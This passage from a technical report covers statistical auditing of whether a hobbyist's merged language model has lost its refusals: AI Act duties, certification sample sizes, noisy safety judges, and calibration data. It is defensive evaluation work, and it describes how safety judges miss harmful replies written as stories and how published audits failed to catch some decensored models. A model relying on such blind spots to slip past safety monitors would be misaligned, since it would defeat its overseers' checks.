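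A merge that removes refusals is arguably a significant change however little computation it uses, since the amount of computation is only an indication. The guidelines leave some room for this argument because they are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. It is plausible for a merge of one of the most advanced models, where lost refusals could change the systemic risk. It is weak for a 7-billion-parameter model, because systemic risk in the Act is specific to the most advanced models, and refusing less is not obviously a change in generality or capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold.

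Even as a provider, the hobbyist would have few duties, and these would cover only the modification. Providers must include evaluation results in their technical documentation, but those who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to draw up that documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act also defines placing a model on the market as something done in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist altogether.

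The company may also have duties if it builds the merge into a product, because the Act has separate rules for providers of AI systems. The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so a contract could still require a paid supplier to disclose the base, the ingredients and the coefficients. If the merge is a free download, the company can ask the hobbyist for these details but can't use the guidelines to compel disclosure.

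## Can a deployer certify that harmful compliance is rare?

A company that can't get records from whoever made the merged model can still test the model itself. It can send the model harmful requests, score the replies, and work out whether the results justify certifying that the harmful compliance rate is below a limit.

Statisticians treat certification as a test of the opposite claim, that the true rate is at or above the limit. The auditor issues the certificate only if results as good as those observed would be improbable under that claim, usually with a chance of 5 percent or less. The auditor may still certify a model whose rate is at or above the limit (a type I error) or withhold the certificate from a model whose rate is below it (a type II error). A type I error exposes users to an unsafe model, so the auditor fixes its chance in advance. A type II error only delays the company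 or deprives it of a useful model, and more data makes it less likely.

### How many requests are needed with perfect labels?

Suppose first that people label every reply and make no errors. If a model fulfils a share L of harmful requests, the chance that it fulfils none of n randomly drawn requests is (1 − L)ⁿ. For a certificate with a limit of L and a 5 percent chance of error, the company needs

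(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

For a limit of 5 percent, this is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the company needs 59 requests without a single harmful reply. It needs 299 for a limit of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the same numbers.

A test that allows no harmful replies often fails good models. A model with a true harmful reply rate of 1 percent, far below the 5 percent limit, would give at least one harmful reply to 59 requests about 45 percent of the time. The test can allow some harmful replies if the company sends more requests.

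| Harmful replies allowed | Requests needed for a 5% limit | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% |

The company has to pick a row before it sees any replies.

These numbers hold only for requests drawn at random from the same source as the sample. If the company draws 59 requests from HarmBench, the certificate covers HarmBench requests in that wording, with those model settings. It doesn't cover jailbreaks or what ordinary users might type. If the certificate only needs to cover a fixed list of 400 requests, and the model always gives the same reply to the same request, the company can run all 400 instead of using a statistical test.

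### Adding an imperfect judge

Reading thousands of replies is expensive, so an auditor may want a judge to score most of them. Feng, Shen and colleagues describe a test for this situation in *Noisy but Valid*. It works as follows:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's replies, and the judge scores the same sample. This gives estimates of the judge's true-positive rate T and false-positive rate F.
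2. The judge alone scores a much larger random sample.
3. The auditor calculates f = F + (T − F)L, the flagged rate that this judge would be expected to give a model exactly at the limit L.
4. The auditor lowers f by a safety margin and certifies the model only if the flagged rate in the large sample is below the result.

With a 5 percent chance of error, the threshold is

threshold = f − 1.645 × √[ f(1 − f)/J + L²T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/m₀ ]

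Here J is the number of replies that only the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable replies in the labelled sample. The first term under the root accounts for random variation in the large sample, the second for uncertainty about the true-positive rate, and the third for uncertainty about the false-positive rate. The factor is 1.645 because a normally distributed variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5 percent of the time.

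Feng, Shen and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged replies and a limit of 25 percent. They then used real data on errors by two small models that classify toxic comments and on unsafe replies by the chat model Alpaca-7B. The rate of false certificates stayed within the intended 5 percent. With an accurate judge, the test passed good models more often than a test on the human labels alone. In a simulation where the judge's true-positive rate was 95 percent, this advantage shrank as its false-positive rate rose. At a false-positive rate of 50 percent, using the judge either didn't improve the test or made it worse.

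A limit of 25 percent is very loose for a refusal audit, though, and false flags matter more at a stricter one.

### A worked case with 500 human labels

Suppose the company wants a limit of 5 percent. People label 500 of the merge's replies and find 10 harmful ones, and the judge scores another 10,000. If the judge's measured true-positive rate is 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 5 percent, it would be expected to flag 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25 percent of replies from a model at the limit. The variance from sampling the 10,000 replies is 0.0000084, and the uncertainty in the true-positive and false-positive rates adds 0.0000225 and 0.0000875. The margin is therefore 1.645 × √0.0001184, or 1.79 percentage points, which puts the threshold for the flagged rate at about 7.5 percent.

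This threshold corresponds to a true rate of (0.0746 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2.9 percent, and a model with that rate passes about half the time. The table compares this with the human labels alone and with other judges. Its last column gives the chance of passing for a model with a true rate of 2 percent, the rate suggested by 10 harmful replies in 500.

| Test | Certify if | True rate with an even chance of passing | Chance that a 2% model passes |
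|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | at most 16 of 500 harmful | 3.3% | 97% |
| Judge with rates of 90% and 1% | flagged rate below 4.3% | 3.7% | 99% |
| Judge with rates of 90% and 5% | flagged rate below 7.5% | 2.9% | 76% |
| Judge with rates of 68% and 5% | flagged rate below 6.2% | 1.8% | 46% |
| Judge with rates of 90% and 5%, known exactly | flagged rate below 8.8% | 4.4% | nearly 100% |

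If the judge's false-positive rate is 5 percent, the company would do better to ignore the judge and use its 500 labels directly. At 1 percent, the judge helps a little. The fourth row is for a rule that requires both judges to flag a reply, and it uses the lowest false-positive rate for that rule consistent with the hand-labelled sample from SkillSafe-Bench. The rule would withhold the certificate from a model with a 2 percent harmful-compliance rate more than half the time.

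The 10,000 extra scores can help so little because the company has to estimate the judge's error rates from the same 500 labels. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone makes up 74 percent of the total variance in the third row. If the company knew the error rates exactly, as in the last row, the judge would help a great deal. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of requests, the true rate with an even chance of passing would rise only from 2.9 to 3.0 percent.

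*Noisy but Valid* also gives a large-sample rule for deciding whether a judge is worth using. For a 5 percent limit, a true rate of 2 percent and a true-positive rate of 90 percent, the judge's false-positive rate must be below about 0.5 percent. The requirement is looser with only 500 labels, as the second row shows. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged between 12 and 19 percent of acceptable replies in the SkillSafe-Bench sample, which is far above both figures.

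### Is the normal approximation sound with ten failures?

The formula assumes that the measured error rates are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a true-positive rate measured on ten harmful replies. If the judge catches nine of them, the exact 95 percent interval for its true-positive rate runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent. If it catches all ten, which would happen 35 percent of the time with a true-positive rate of 90 percent, the formula assigns no uncertainty to the true-positive rate.

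*Noisy but Valid* guarantees that the chance of a false certificate is at most 5 percent plus error terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of each sample size. For a sample of ten harmful replies, that square root is only about 3, and the theorem doesn't give numerical values for the error terms. The guarantee therefore doesn't settle whether a deployer can certify that harmful compliance is rare.

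The approximation still seems tolerable here. Only a model at or above the limit can receive a false certificate, and 500 replies from such a model would include about 25 harmful ones, not 10. The uncertain true-positive rate also has little effect, because the formula multiplies it by the 5 percent limit. For a model exactly at the limit, with the 1 percent judge, the chance of a false certificate is roughly 4 percent, calculated from the possible label counts.

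A company can avoid the approximation by using exact bounds, which Feng, Shen and colleagues suggest for rare failures. Suppose the judge with a false-positive rate of 5 percent flags 6.7 percent of the merge's replies. If the company divided its 5 percent error allowance equally among the flagged rate and the judge's two error rates, and assumed the worst value within each bound, it would know only that the true rate is below about 8 percent, so it couldn't certify the model. The labels alone would be enough to certify it, because a model at the limit gives 10 or fewer harmful replies in 500 only about 0.05 percent of the time.

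*Noisy but Valid* describes a case where a small labelled sample led to a false certificate. A toxicity classifier had a true error rate of 41 percent, and the limit was 30 percent. In 25 labelled examples, the judge caught all 8 of the classifier's errors but also wrongly flagged 9 of 17 correct answers, a false-positive rate of 53 percent. The resulting threshold was about 46 percent, and the judge flagged 44.7 percent of the large sample, so the classifier passed. An auditor could have noticed the problem, because a judge with a false-positive rate of 53 percent should flag at least 53 percent of answers. Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's errors gives a true error rate of minus 17 percent, and an impossible value like this is a good reason to collect more labels before certifying anything.

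### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same two samples without estimating the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's flagged rate on the large sample and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled one:

estimate = flagged rate in the large sample − (flagged rate − harmful rate) in the labelled sample

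Suppose the judge flags 6.7 percent of the 10,000 replies. Of the 500 labelled replies, it flags 34 (6.8 percent) and people mark 10 as harmful (2.0 percent). The judge overstates the rate by 4.8 percentage points on this sample, so the estimated rate of harmful replies among the 10,000 is 6.7 − 4.8 = 1.9 percent.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge contributes. It adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flagged rates in the two samples to the harmful rate in the human labels. A fraction of 1 gives the original method, and a fraction of 0 ignores the judge. The auditor picks the fraction that makes the estimate most precise, so for large samples a bad judge can't make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

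In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for how much each method's estimate varies. For the worked case with a true rate of 2 percent, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points.

| Method | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correction using the judge's error rates | 1.19 | 0.57 |
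| Original prediction-powered inference | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 0.42 |

PPI++ helps even with the weaker judge, giving an estimate as precise as one from about 640 human labels. With the better judge, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,100. This fits a result by Dorner and colleagues (2025), who showed that such corrections save at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If an acceptable reply counts as a correct answer, a merge with a 2 percent harmful compliance rate is 98 percent accurate. The weaker judge, at about 95 percent accuracy, saves about a fifth of the labels, while the better one, at about 99 percent, saves slightly more than half.

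Chen and colleagues found the same ranking on real data, using people's choices between answers from two chat models, with human labels for a tenth of the data. PPI++ gave 90 percent intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction using the judge's error rates. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected labels in some cases never contained the true value. But the rates in this data were near 50 percent, and the lowest rate in their simulations was 10 percent, so they did not test the methods on rare failures.

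When harmful replies are rare, a test can wrongly certify a model more often than advertised. In their version of the test with prediction-powered inference, Feng, Shen and colleagues calculate the margin from the observed harmful rate instead of the limit, so a lucky sample with few harmful replies also gets a smaller margin. If the limit is 5 percent and the judge's labels add no information, this test would certify a model with 18 harmful replies in 500. A model with a true rate of exactly 5 percent gives 18 or fewer about 9 percent of the time. An auditor who wants the advertised 5 percent error rate can calculate the variance at the limit or use an exact method.

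Another way to get more from few labels is to restrict the judge's possible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate and both judge error rates together, and keeps the error rates within ranges calculated from the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or 30 percent when replies were also grouped by the judge's confidence. However, it introduces some bias if a true error rate lies outside its range. The lower error can justify that bias in an estimate, but the bias is risky in a certificate because it could make a model look safer than it is.

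### Screening many merges

The 5 percent chance of error applies to a single test. If the company tests 20 merges that all have a true harmful compliance rate of exactly 5 percent, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A merge chosen because it passed may therefore have passed only by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance by the number of tests. Each of the 20 merges then gets 0.25 percent and, with no harmful replies allowed, needs 117 requests instead of 59. The correction works even if the company sends every merge the same requests. Alternatively, the company can choose its favourite merge with one set of requests and certify only that merge with a fresh set. It doesn't need a correction then, because it runs only one certification test.

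Each time a company repairs a model and tests it again, it has another chance to certify the model wrongly. If the company doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first test, 1.25 percent on the second, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. To certify that the model complies with at most 5 percent of harmful requests, the first three tests would need 72, 86 and 99 requests, with no harmful replies.

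### Checking the results as they arrive

Auditors are often tempted to check the results early and add requests if the model fails. Suppose the company planned for 59 requests and no harmful replies, but the model gives one. The first table in this section allows one harmful reply in 93 requests, so the company sends 34 more. If more harmful replies appear, it extends the test to 124 requests with two allowed, then to 153 with three, then to 181 with four. Each row is valid by itself, but a model exactly at the limit would pass at one of these five points about 12 percent of the time. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn about using fixed-sample tests this way.

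An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false certificate at or below 5 percent no matter when the auditor stops. In one such test, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each reply that the model's rate of harmful compliance is below the limit. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if the true rate is at or above the limit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who reaches 20 dollars can stop and certify the model. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same stopping rule to evaluations that collect judgments in rounds.

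For a limit of 5 percent, the auditor could bet that the true rate is 1 percent. An acceptable reply multiplies the auditor's money by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The bet is fair if the model is exactly at the limit, because the average multiplier is then 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.

| Harmful replies so far | Requests needed if fixed in advance | Requests needed if checking after every reply |
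|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |
| 4 | 181 | 233 |

Being able to stop at any point requires between 22 and 29 percent more requests here. A bolder auditor could bet that the model never complies. That takes only 59 requests if no reply is harmful, but a single harmful reply loses all the money.

Some anytime-valid methods cost far more. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin around the observed failure rate that holds for all sample sizes at once:

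margin after n replies = √[ ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05) / (2n) ]

Even if no replies are harmful, it takes 1,222 requests for this margin to fall to 5 percent. The formula doesn't account for the fact that outcomes vary much less when failures are rare, so it is a poor choice for a refusal certificate.

Tests based on betting can also use a judge's predictions. Zhou, Xie and Liu compare two versions of a model, using the judge to predict each outcome and human labels, collected one at a time, to correct the predictions. The auditor sets a tolerance and stops when there is enough evidence that the new version is better, worse or about the same. In their tests on question-answering data, the method needed fewer labels than the alternatives. A company could use the same approach to test whether a merged model complies more often than its base, but the study measured accuracy, not refusals. Zhou, Xie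 and Liu also cite a method by Park and colleagues (2025) that tests whether a single model's risk is below a limit, which is closer to the certificate discussed here. Standard prediction-powered inference is less flexible because, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, most work in that area assumes that earlier results don't influence what the auditor samples next.

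### Choosing prompts to find failures

An auditor who sees a merged model help with a fake invoice will naturally try more invoice requests. This is a good way to find problems, but the replies can't be used to certify an average rate of harmful compliance because the requests weren't chosen at random.

A low average rate of harmful compliance can hide a high rate on one kind of request. Suppose 5 percent of the stated requests concern invoice fraud, and the merged model fulfils 60 percent of those and none of the others. Its overall rate is 3 percent, so it could properly receive a certificate with a 5 percent limit, even though it would be a terrible choice for an accounting office.

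In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use betting to test for such weaknesses. The auditor tests the claim that the model performs acceptably in every group of inputs above a chosen size, and can pick a new group after every result as long as the next input is a random draw from that group. In the invoice example, if the claim is that the model complies with at most 5 percent of fraud requests, the auditor could bet that the rate is 50 percent. Each harmful reply then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.5/0.05 = 10, so two in a row are enough to reject the claim. Showing that a merge has a weak spot can therefore take far fewer requests than certifying that its average compliance rate is low.

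Zhou, Vossler and colleagues deliberately weakened the chemistry performance of a system that answers science questions. An auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed as few as 15 to 25 answers to detect it. An adaptive auditor without that knowledge found the weakness more often than auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. They also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. This system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

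Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. A pass shows that this auditor's strategy did not keep finding weak groups, and the auditor can declare a pass only after using up a budget set in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists, and only as the budget becomes very large. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had the planted weakness. A company can run both kinds of audit, but it should keep the targeted requests out of the random sample it uses for the certificate.

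## What calibration data would an audit need?

Audits of refusal depend on numbers that somebody took from labelled examples, such as a judge's error rates or Messenger's PASS threshold of 3.5. For a merged model, those examples usually come from other models. A company that wants to rely on an audit of the hobbyist's merge needs three collections of its own:

- *reply labels*: people's verdicts on replies that the merged model itself wrote, to measure the judge
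- *a prompt set*: harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, in the languages, topics and formats that the staff will use
- *a model population*: models whose behaviour somebody has measured, to set thresholds for audits of activations and weights

### Why labels from the base model do not suffice

Other people may already have labelled replies from the public chat model that the merge started from. However, the judge's error rates measured on those labels may not apply to the merge.

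Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of the base model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable ones. As in the worked certificate case, a limit of 5 percent gives a threshold of about 7.5 percent for the flagged rate. But the merge writes differently, and the judge catches only 60 percent of its harmful replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The merge's true harmful compliance rate is 9 percent.

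| Replies from the merge | Share of all replies | Share of these that the judge flags | Contribution to the flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
| Acceptable | 91% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.2% |

The flagged rate of 7.2 percent is below the threshold, and correcting it with the base model's error rates gives an estimate of 2.6 percent, so the company certifies a model whose true failure rate is nearly twice the limit. With 10,000 judged replies, this mistake would happen about 82 percent of the time, and judging more replies would make it almost certain. With the right error rates, a model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 4.9 percent, and the merged model would clearly fail the audit.

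*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration replies and the test replies, which isn't true here. If it were, the paper's correction would work even when the two sets have different shares of harmful replies, but prediction-powered inference would not. Suppose the judge flags 90 percent of harmful replies and 5 percent of harmless ones from both models, and the base complies with 2 percent of requests and the merge with 9 percent. The correction gives 9.0 percent for the merge, but prediction-powered inference with the base's labels gives 8.0 percent, because it subtracts the judge's average error on the base, which depends on how many of the base's replies are harmful.

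Several experiments suggest that judges' error rates change with the writer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in other styles, which hardly changed how people judged them. In a storytelling style, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate on harmful replies rose by 24 percentage points, and two other judges' miss rates rose by 20 and 12 points. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. The hobbyist's merge contains a role-play model, which might add a habit of storytelling.

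An apologetic opening can also affect which of two answers a language model judges safer. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), it shifted the preferences of nine of the 11 models tested by more than 2 percent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on replies from four models. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. These figures are low partly because the sample included only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The difference between the two models is more informative here than the accuracy levels. *Beyond Creed* (2026) reports that the same two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on a Llama model's replies, 0.72 on a Gemma model's and 0.58 on a Qwen model's. This is weaker evidence of a difference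 between models because kappa also changes with the share of harmful replies.

None of these experiments compared a merge with its own base, so the rates of 60 and 2 percent are only illustrative. The company can avoid the problem by labelling replies from the merge. At a true rate of 9 percent, 500 random replies would include about 45 harmful ones, and even a random sample of 59 would have a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one.

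### How to spend 500 labels

If the merge complies with only 2 percent of harmful requests, 500 random replies include about ten harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with ten labelled examples of each kind. This takes few labels when half the answers are wrong, but here finding ten harmful replies would use up the budget. Ten is also too few to expose a weak judge. A judge that detects 60 percent of harmful replies would still detect eight or more out of ten about 17 percent of the time.

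The company can find more harmful replies by having two judges score every reply first. It then labels a large share of the replies that either judge flagged and a smaller share of the rest, choosing at random within each group. Here is an invented result for 10,000 replies.

| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Replies each label represents | Estimated harmful replies |
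|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 250 | 125 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Judges disagreed | 750 | 150 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Neither flagged | 9,000 | 225 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 69 | | 200 |

The labelled sample contains 69 harmful replies instead of about ten. The estimated rate is 200 in 10,000, or 2 percent. Without the sampling weights, it would be 69 in 500, or 13.8 percent. The weights are just as important for measuring the judges' accuracy. A rule that requires both judges to flag a reply caught 60 of the 69 harmful replies in the sample, an unweighted true-positive rate of 87 percent. With the weights, the rule caught an estimated 120 of 200, or 60 percent.

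The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for 500 random labels, so the targeted labels give about the same precision as 1,000 random ones. Roughly half of that gain comes from knowing the size of each group, since the company would get a standard error of 0.53 if it labelled 500 random replies and weighted them by group afterwards.

The estimates depend heavily on the single harmful reply that neither judge flagged. If the labellers had found no harmful replies in that group, the estimated rate would be 1.6 percent and the two-judge rule's true-positive rate would be 75 percent. If they had found two, the figures would be 2.4 and 50 percent. Skipping the unflagged replies to save labels is therefore a mistake. For the most precise estimate of the rate, about two thirds of the labels should go to them.

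In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers read only the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, and found 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) These labels give a good idea of how many flags were false, but they don't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. Agreement between judges can't replace the missing labels, because for some kinds of request the paper's four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human readers.

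Targeted labels are less helpful for a certificate. If the company divides its 5 percent error allowance equally among the three groups and takes an exact upper bound for each, it can conclude only that at most 4.6 percent of the 10,000 replies are harmful. Ten harmful replies among 500 random ones would give a bound of 3.4 percent. A company that needs both to certify the model and to measure the judge's accuracy could label 181 random replies, certify the model if at most four are harmful, and spend the other 319 labels mostly on flagged and disputed replies. A model with a true harmful rate of 2 percent would then pass 70 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent if all 500 labels were random.

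Labelling 500 replies at a minute each takes about eight hours. The labellers first need to agree on what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if it tried to help, even if its instructions would not have worked, but a company might decide otherwise. Its hired labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers checked 90 of their assignments and found 95 percent agreement.

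The company also needs separate labels for choosing a judge. If it tries five judges on the same 500 replies and keeps the best, that judge's error rates will look lower than they are. *Noisy but Valid* recommends a separate set for this choice, or a correction for the number of judges tried.

### Matching harmful and harmless prompts

A merged model that gives no harmful help in German may be refusing or may have become bad at German. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that call software tools, separates these cases by pairing harmful scenarios with harmless tasks that use the same tools, system prompts and languages. The 30 models completed 2,733 of the 3,300 harmless requests, or 83 percent. In the remaining 17 percent, a model that took no harmful action in the paired scenario may have been unable to take one.

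The two prompts in a pair should differ in little except the harm. *RefusalBench* (2026) contains 47 sets of three research requests about protein design. Within each set, only the target protein changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues checked that prompts at the three risk levels were of similar length and that no technical word appeared at only one level. For the accountants, a harmful request might be to draft an invoice for goods that the company never delivered, and the harmless one to draft a credit note for the same goods. A model that reacts only to the words "never delivered" would refuse both.

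Comparing a model's refusals on risky prompts with its refusals on their harmless counterparts can change how models rank. Among the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusals but had the largest gap between its refusal rates on the riskiest and the harmless prompts, at 79 percentage points.

A company that fills its prompt set from public collections will get fewer distinct requests than it expects. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) pooled requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT with 30 of its own. Removing 183 near-duplicates, about 17 percent of the pool, left 875 requests. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 45 overlapped with the same sources. The company should remove duplicates before it divides the prompts into calibration and test data, because copies of one request in both sets make the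 test easier than it looks.

Public collections also contain few invoices, so the company has to write some prompts itself, in the formats its staff use, such as long pasted documents or conversations of several turns. If it wants a separate certificate for each of four languages, with one 5 percent error allowance shared across all four, it must test 86 harmful prompts per language and get no harmful replies. A single language would require 59.

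### Controls that an intact model should refuse

Before using any human labels, the company can send the merged model a few positive controls, which are requests so plainly harmful that any model with intact refusals should decline them. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15. Each has an explicit harmful goal, asks for practical steps, mentions no defensive or medical purpose, and is specific enough that reviewers would independently expect a refusal. The researchers sent each control to each of the 19 models five times and expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95 percent of the time.

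| Refusals in 75 trials | Models |
|---|---|
| 72 to 75 | 8, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and four Claude models |
| 67 | Nemotron 3 Super 120B |
| 7 to 55 | 7, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.4 Mini |
| 1 | Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 |

Three models that nobody had tampered with refused only one trial in 75. If the hobbyist had started from one of these, the merge would fail the controls even if it refused as often as the original. The company should therefore run the controls on the reference model first and keep only those that the model refuses. It also needs to run that model in the same way as the merge, because the Claude models' refusals were all blocks by a content filter around the model, and a merge running on the company's own computers has no such filter.

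The pass mark needs to allow a few answers, because a model with a 99 percent chance of refusing each trial would still answer at least one of 75 more than half the time. Allowing three answers, as the 95 percent standard does, lowers that model's chance of failing to below 1 percent if the trials are independent.

Passing the controls is weak evidence. Five trials of the same prompt tend to have the same result, so 75 refusals from 15 prompts are closer to 15 observations than to 75. Even 15 refusals out of 15 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18 percent on requests of that kind. However, the company can immediately reject a merge that fails controls its reference model passes.

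### What the model population must contain

A score from an activation or weight audit means little until the auditor knows how intact and damaged models score. The models used in the published audits don't cover the company's case.

| | Messenger | Hurtado | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 | 94 | 120 merges |
| Merges with harmless ingredients | none | 9 | 60 |
| Merges with an uncensored ingredient | none | none | 60 |
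| Merge coefficients | – | whatever the makers chose | five, from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Safety-strengthened models | none | none | none |
| Models decensored by ordinary training | 3 | some, and 6 in a separate check | 1, in a smaller test |
| Thresholds tested on unseen families | no, on one unseen model at a time | yes | no |

Ma and colleagues' grid is the best template for the merges, but they built it to measure behaviour and ran their overlap test on the components before merging. A company that sets thresholds for merges needs both measurements on the same merged models. It also needs merges at several coefficients, because the energy fraction doesn't measure an edit's strength.

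The calibration population should include safety-strengthened models because the weight measure can't distinguish strengthened refusal from deleted refusal. It should also include models decensored by ordinary training, because the overlap test missed Orion and the activation scanner missed DarkIdol. Some whole model families should not be used to choose the threshold, since the next merge may come from a family the auditor has never seen.

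The company can make many of these models itself, because merging needs no training. It will know their recipes but still has to measure how they behave. If it labelled Llama's merge with the uncensored ingredient "unsafe" from the recipe alone, even at a coefficient of 0.2, it would set the threshold to flag a model that refuses about as often as its base. It also has to check the judge on replies from each kind of model, for the same reason that labels from the base were not enough for the merge.

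The number of models needed depends on the claim. If a fixed threshold catches all of 29 new models that have lost their refusals, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the threshold misses fewer than 10 percent of such models. Showing a false-alarm rate below 10 percent likewise takes 29 intact models with no false alarms. Hurtado's test used nine merges, so even a perfect result would only have shown a false-alarm rate below 28 percent.

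Those 29 models need to be independent. Merges that differ only in their coefficient are not independent, so Ma and colleagues' 120 merges are closer to six cases, one for each pair of base and ingredient. *Lumen-bench* illustrates how much this dependence can widen an interval. In the 2,323 cases where models had completed the harmless task, they took the harmful action 11.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.0 to 18.5 percent because the calculation groups results by model. Treating all the cases as independent would narrow it to about 10.0 to 12.5 percent.

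### When to calibrate again

A calibration applies to one merge, one judge and one way of using them. The company should repeat part of the work after any of five changes.

| Change | Reply labels | Prompt set | Model population |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ingredient | label new replies | keep | add merges with that kind of ingredient |
| New coefficient | label new replies | keep | add merges if it is outside the tested range |
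| New judge, version or judge instructions | keep the human labels and let the new judge score the same replies | keep | score the models' replies again |
| New chat template or system prompt | label new replies | keep | measure behaviour and activations again; weight scores stay the same |
| New use, language or group of users | label replies to the new prompts | extend | measure behaviour on the new prompts |

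Changing the system prompt can greatly change how often a model refuses. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives on five models, using 36 of their prompts, the refusal rates of the three models from outside Anthropic moved by 27 to 87 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt can also change its error rates, as it did for toxic comments in *Noisy but Valid*.

The company can't assume that nothing has changed because the flagged rate is steady. In the example with the base model's labels, the judge misses more harmful replies, which hides the rise in harmful compliance. Labelling a small fresh sample is a better check. If the labellers find 20 harmful replies and weight them for how they were sampled, a drop in the judge's true-positive rate from 90 to 60 percent will usually be obvious.

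### A minimum specification

The numbers below are for a limit of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of error. "Derived" means that a number is calculated from a stated target, and "judgement" means that a careful auditor could reasonably choose a different one.

| Data | Minimum | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies from the merge, with human labels | 181, of which at most 4 harmful | derived | certifies the 5% limit |
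| Further labels, mostly on flagged and disputed replies | 319 | judgement | brings the total to 500, about a day's reading |
| Labels that a second person checks | 90 | judgement | same number as in *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
| Harmful prompts for a separate certificate in each of four languages | 86 per language, with no harmful replies | derived | one error allowance for all four |
| Harmless prompts | one partner for each harmful prompt | judgement | separates refusal from inability |
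| Positive controls | 15 prompts that the reference model refuses, five trials each | judgement | same number as in *RefusalBench* |
| Answers allowed in the 75 control trials | 3 | derived | follows from the 95% standard, which is itself a judgement |
| Kinds of model | intact merges, merges that lost refusals, safety-strengthened models, models decensored by ordinary training | judgement | covers the known failures of published audits |
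| Independent models of each kind, not used to set the threshold | 29, with no errors | derived | error rate below 10% for that kind |
| Merge coefficients | five, from 0.2 to 1.0 | judgement | same grid as Ma and colleagues |
| Unseen families | each family held out in turn | judgement | same test as Hurtado's |
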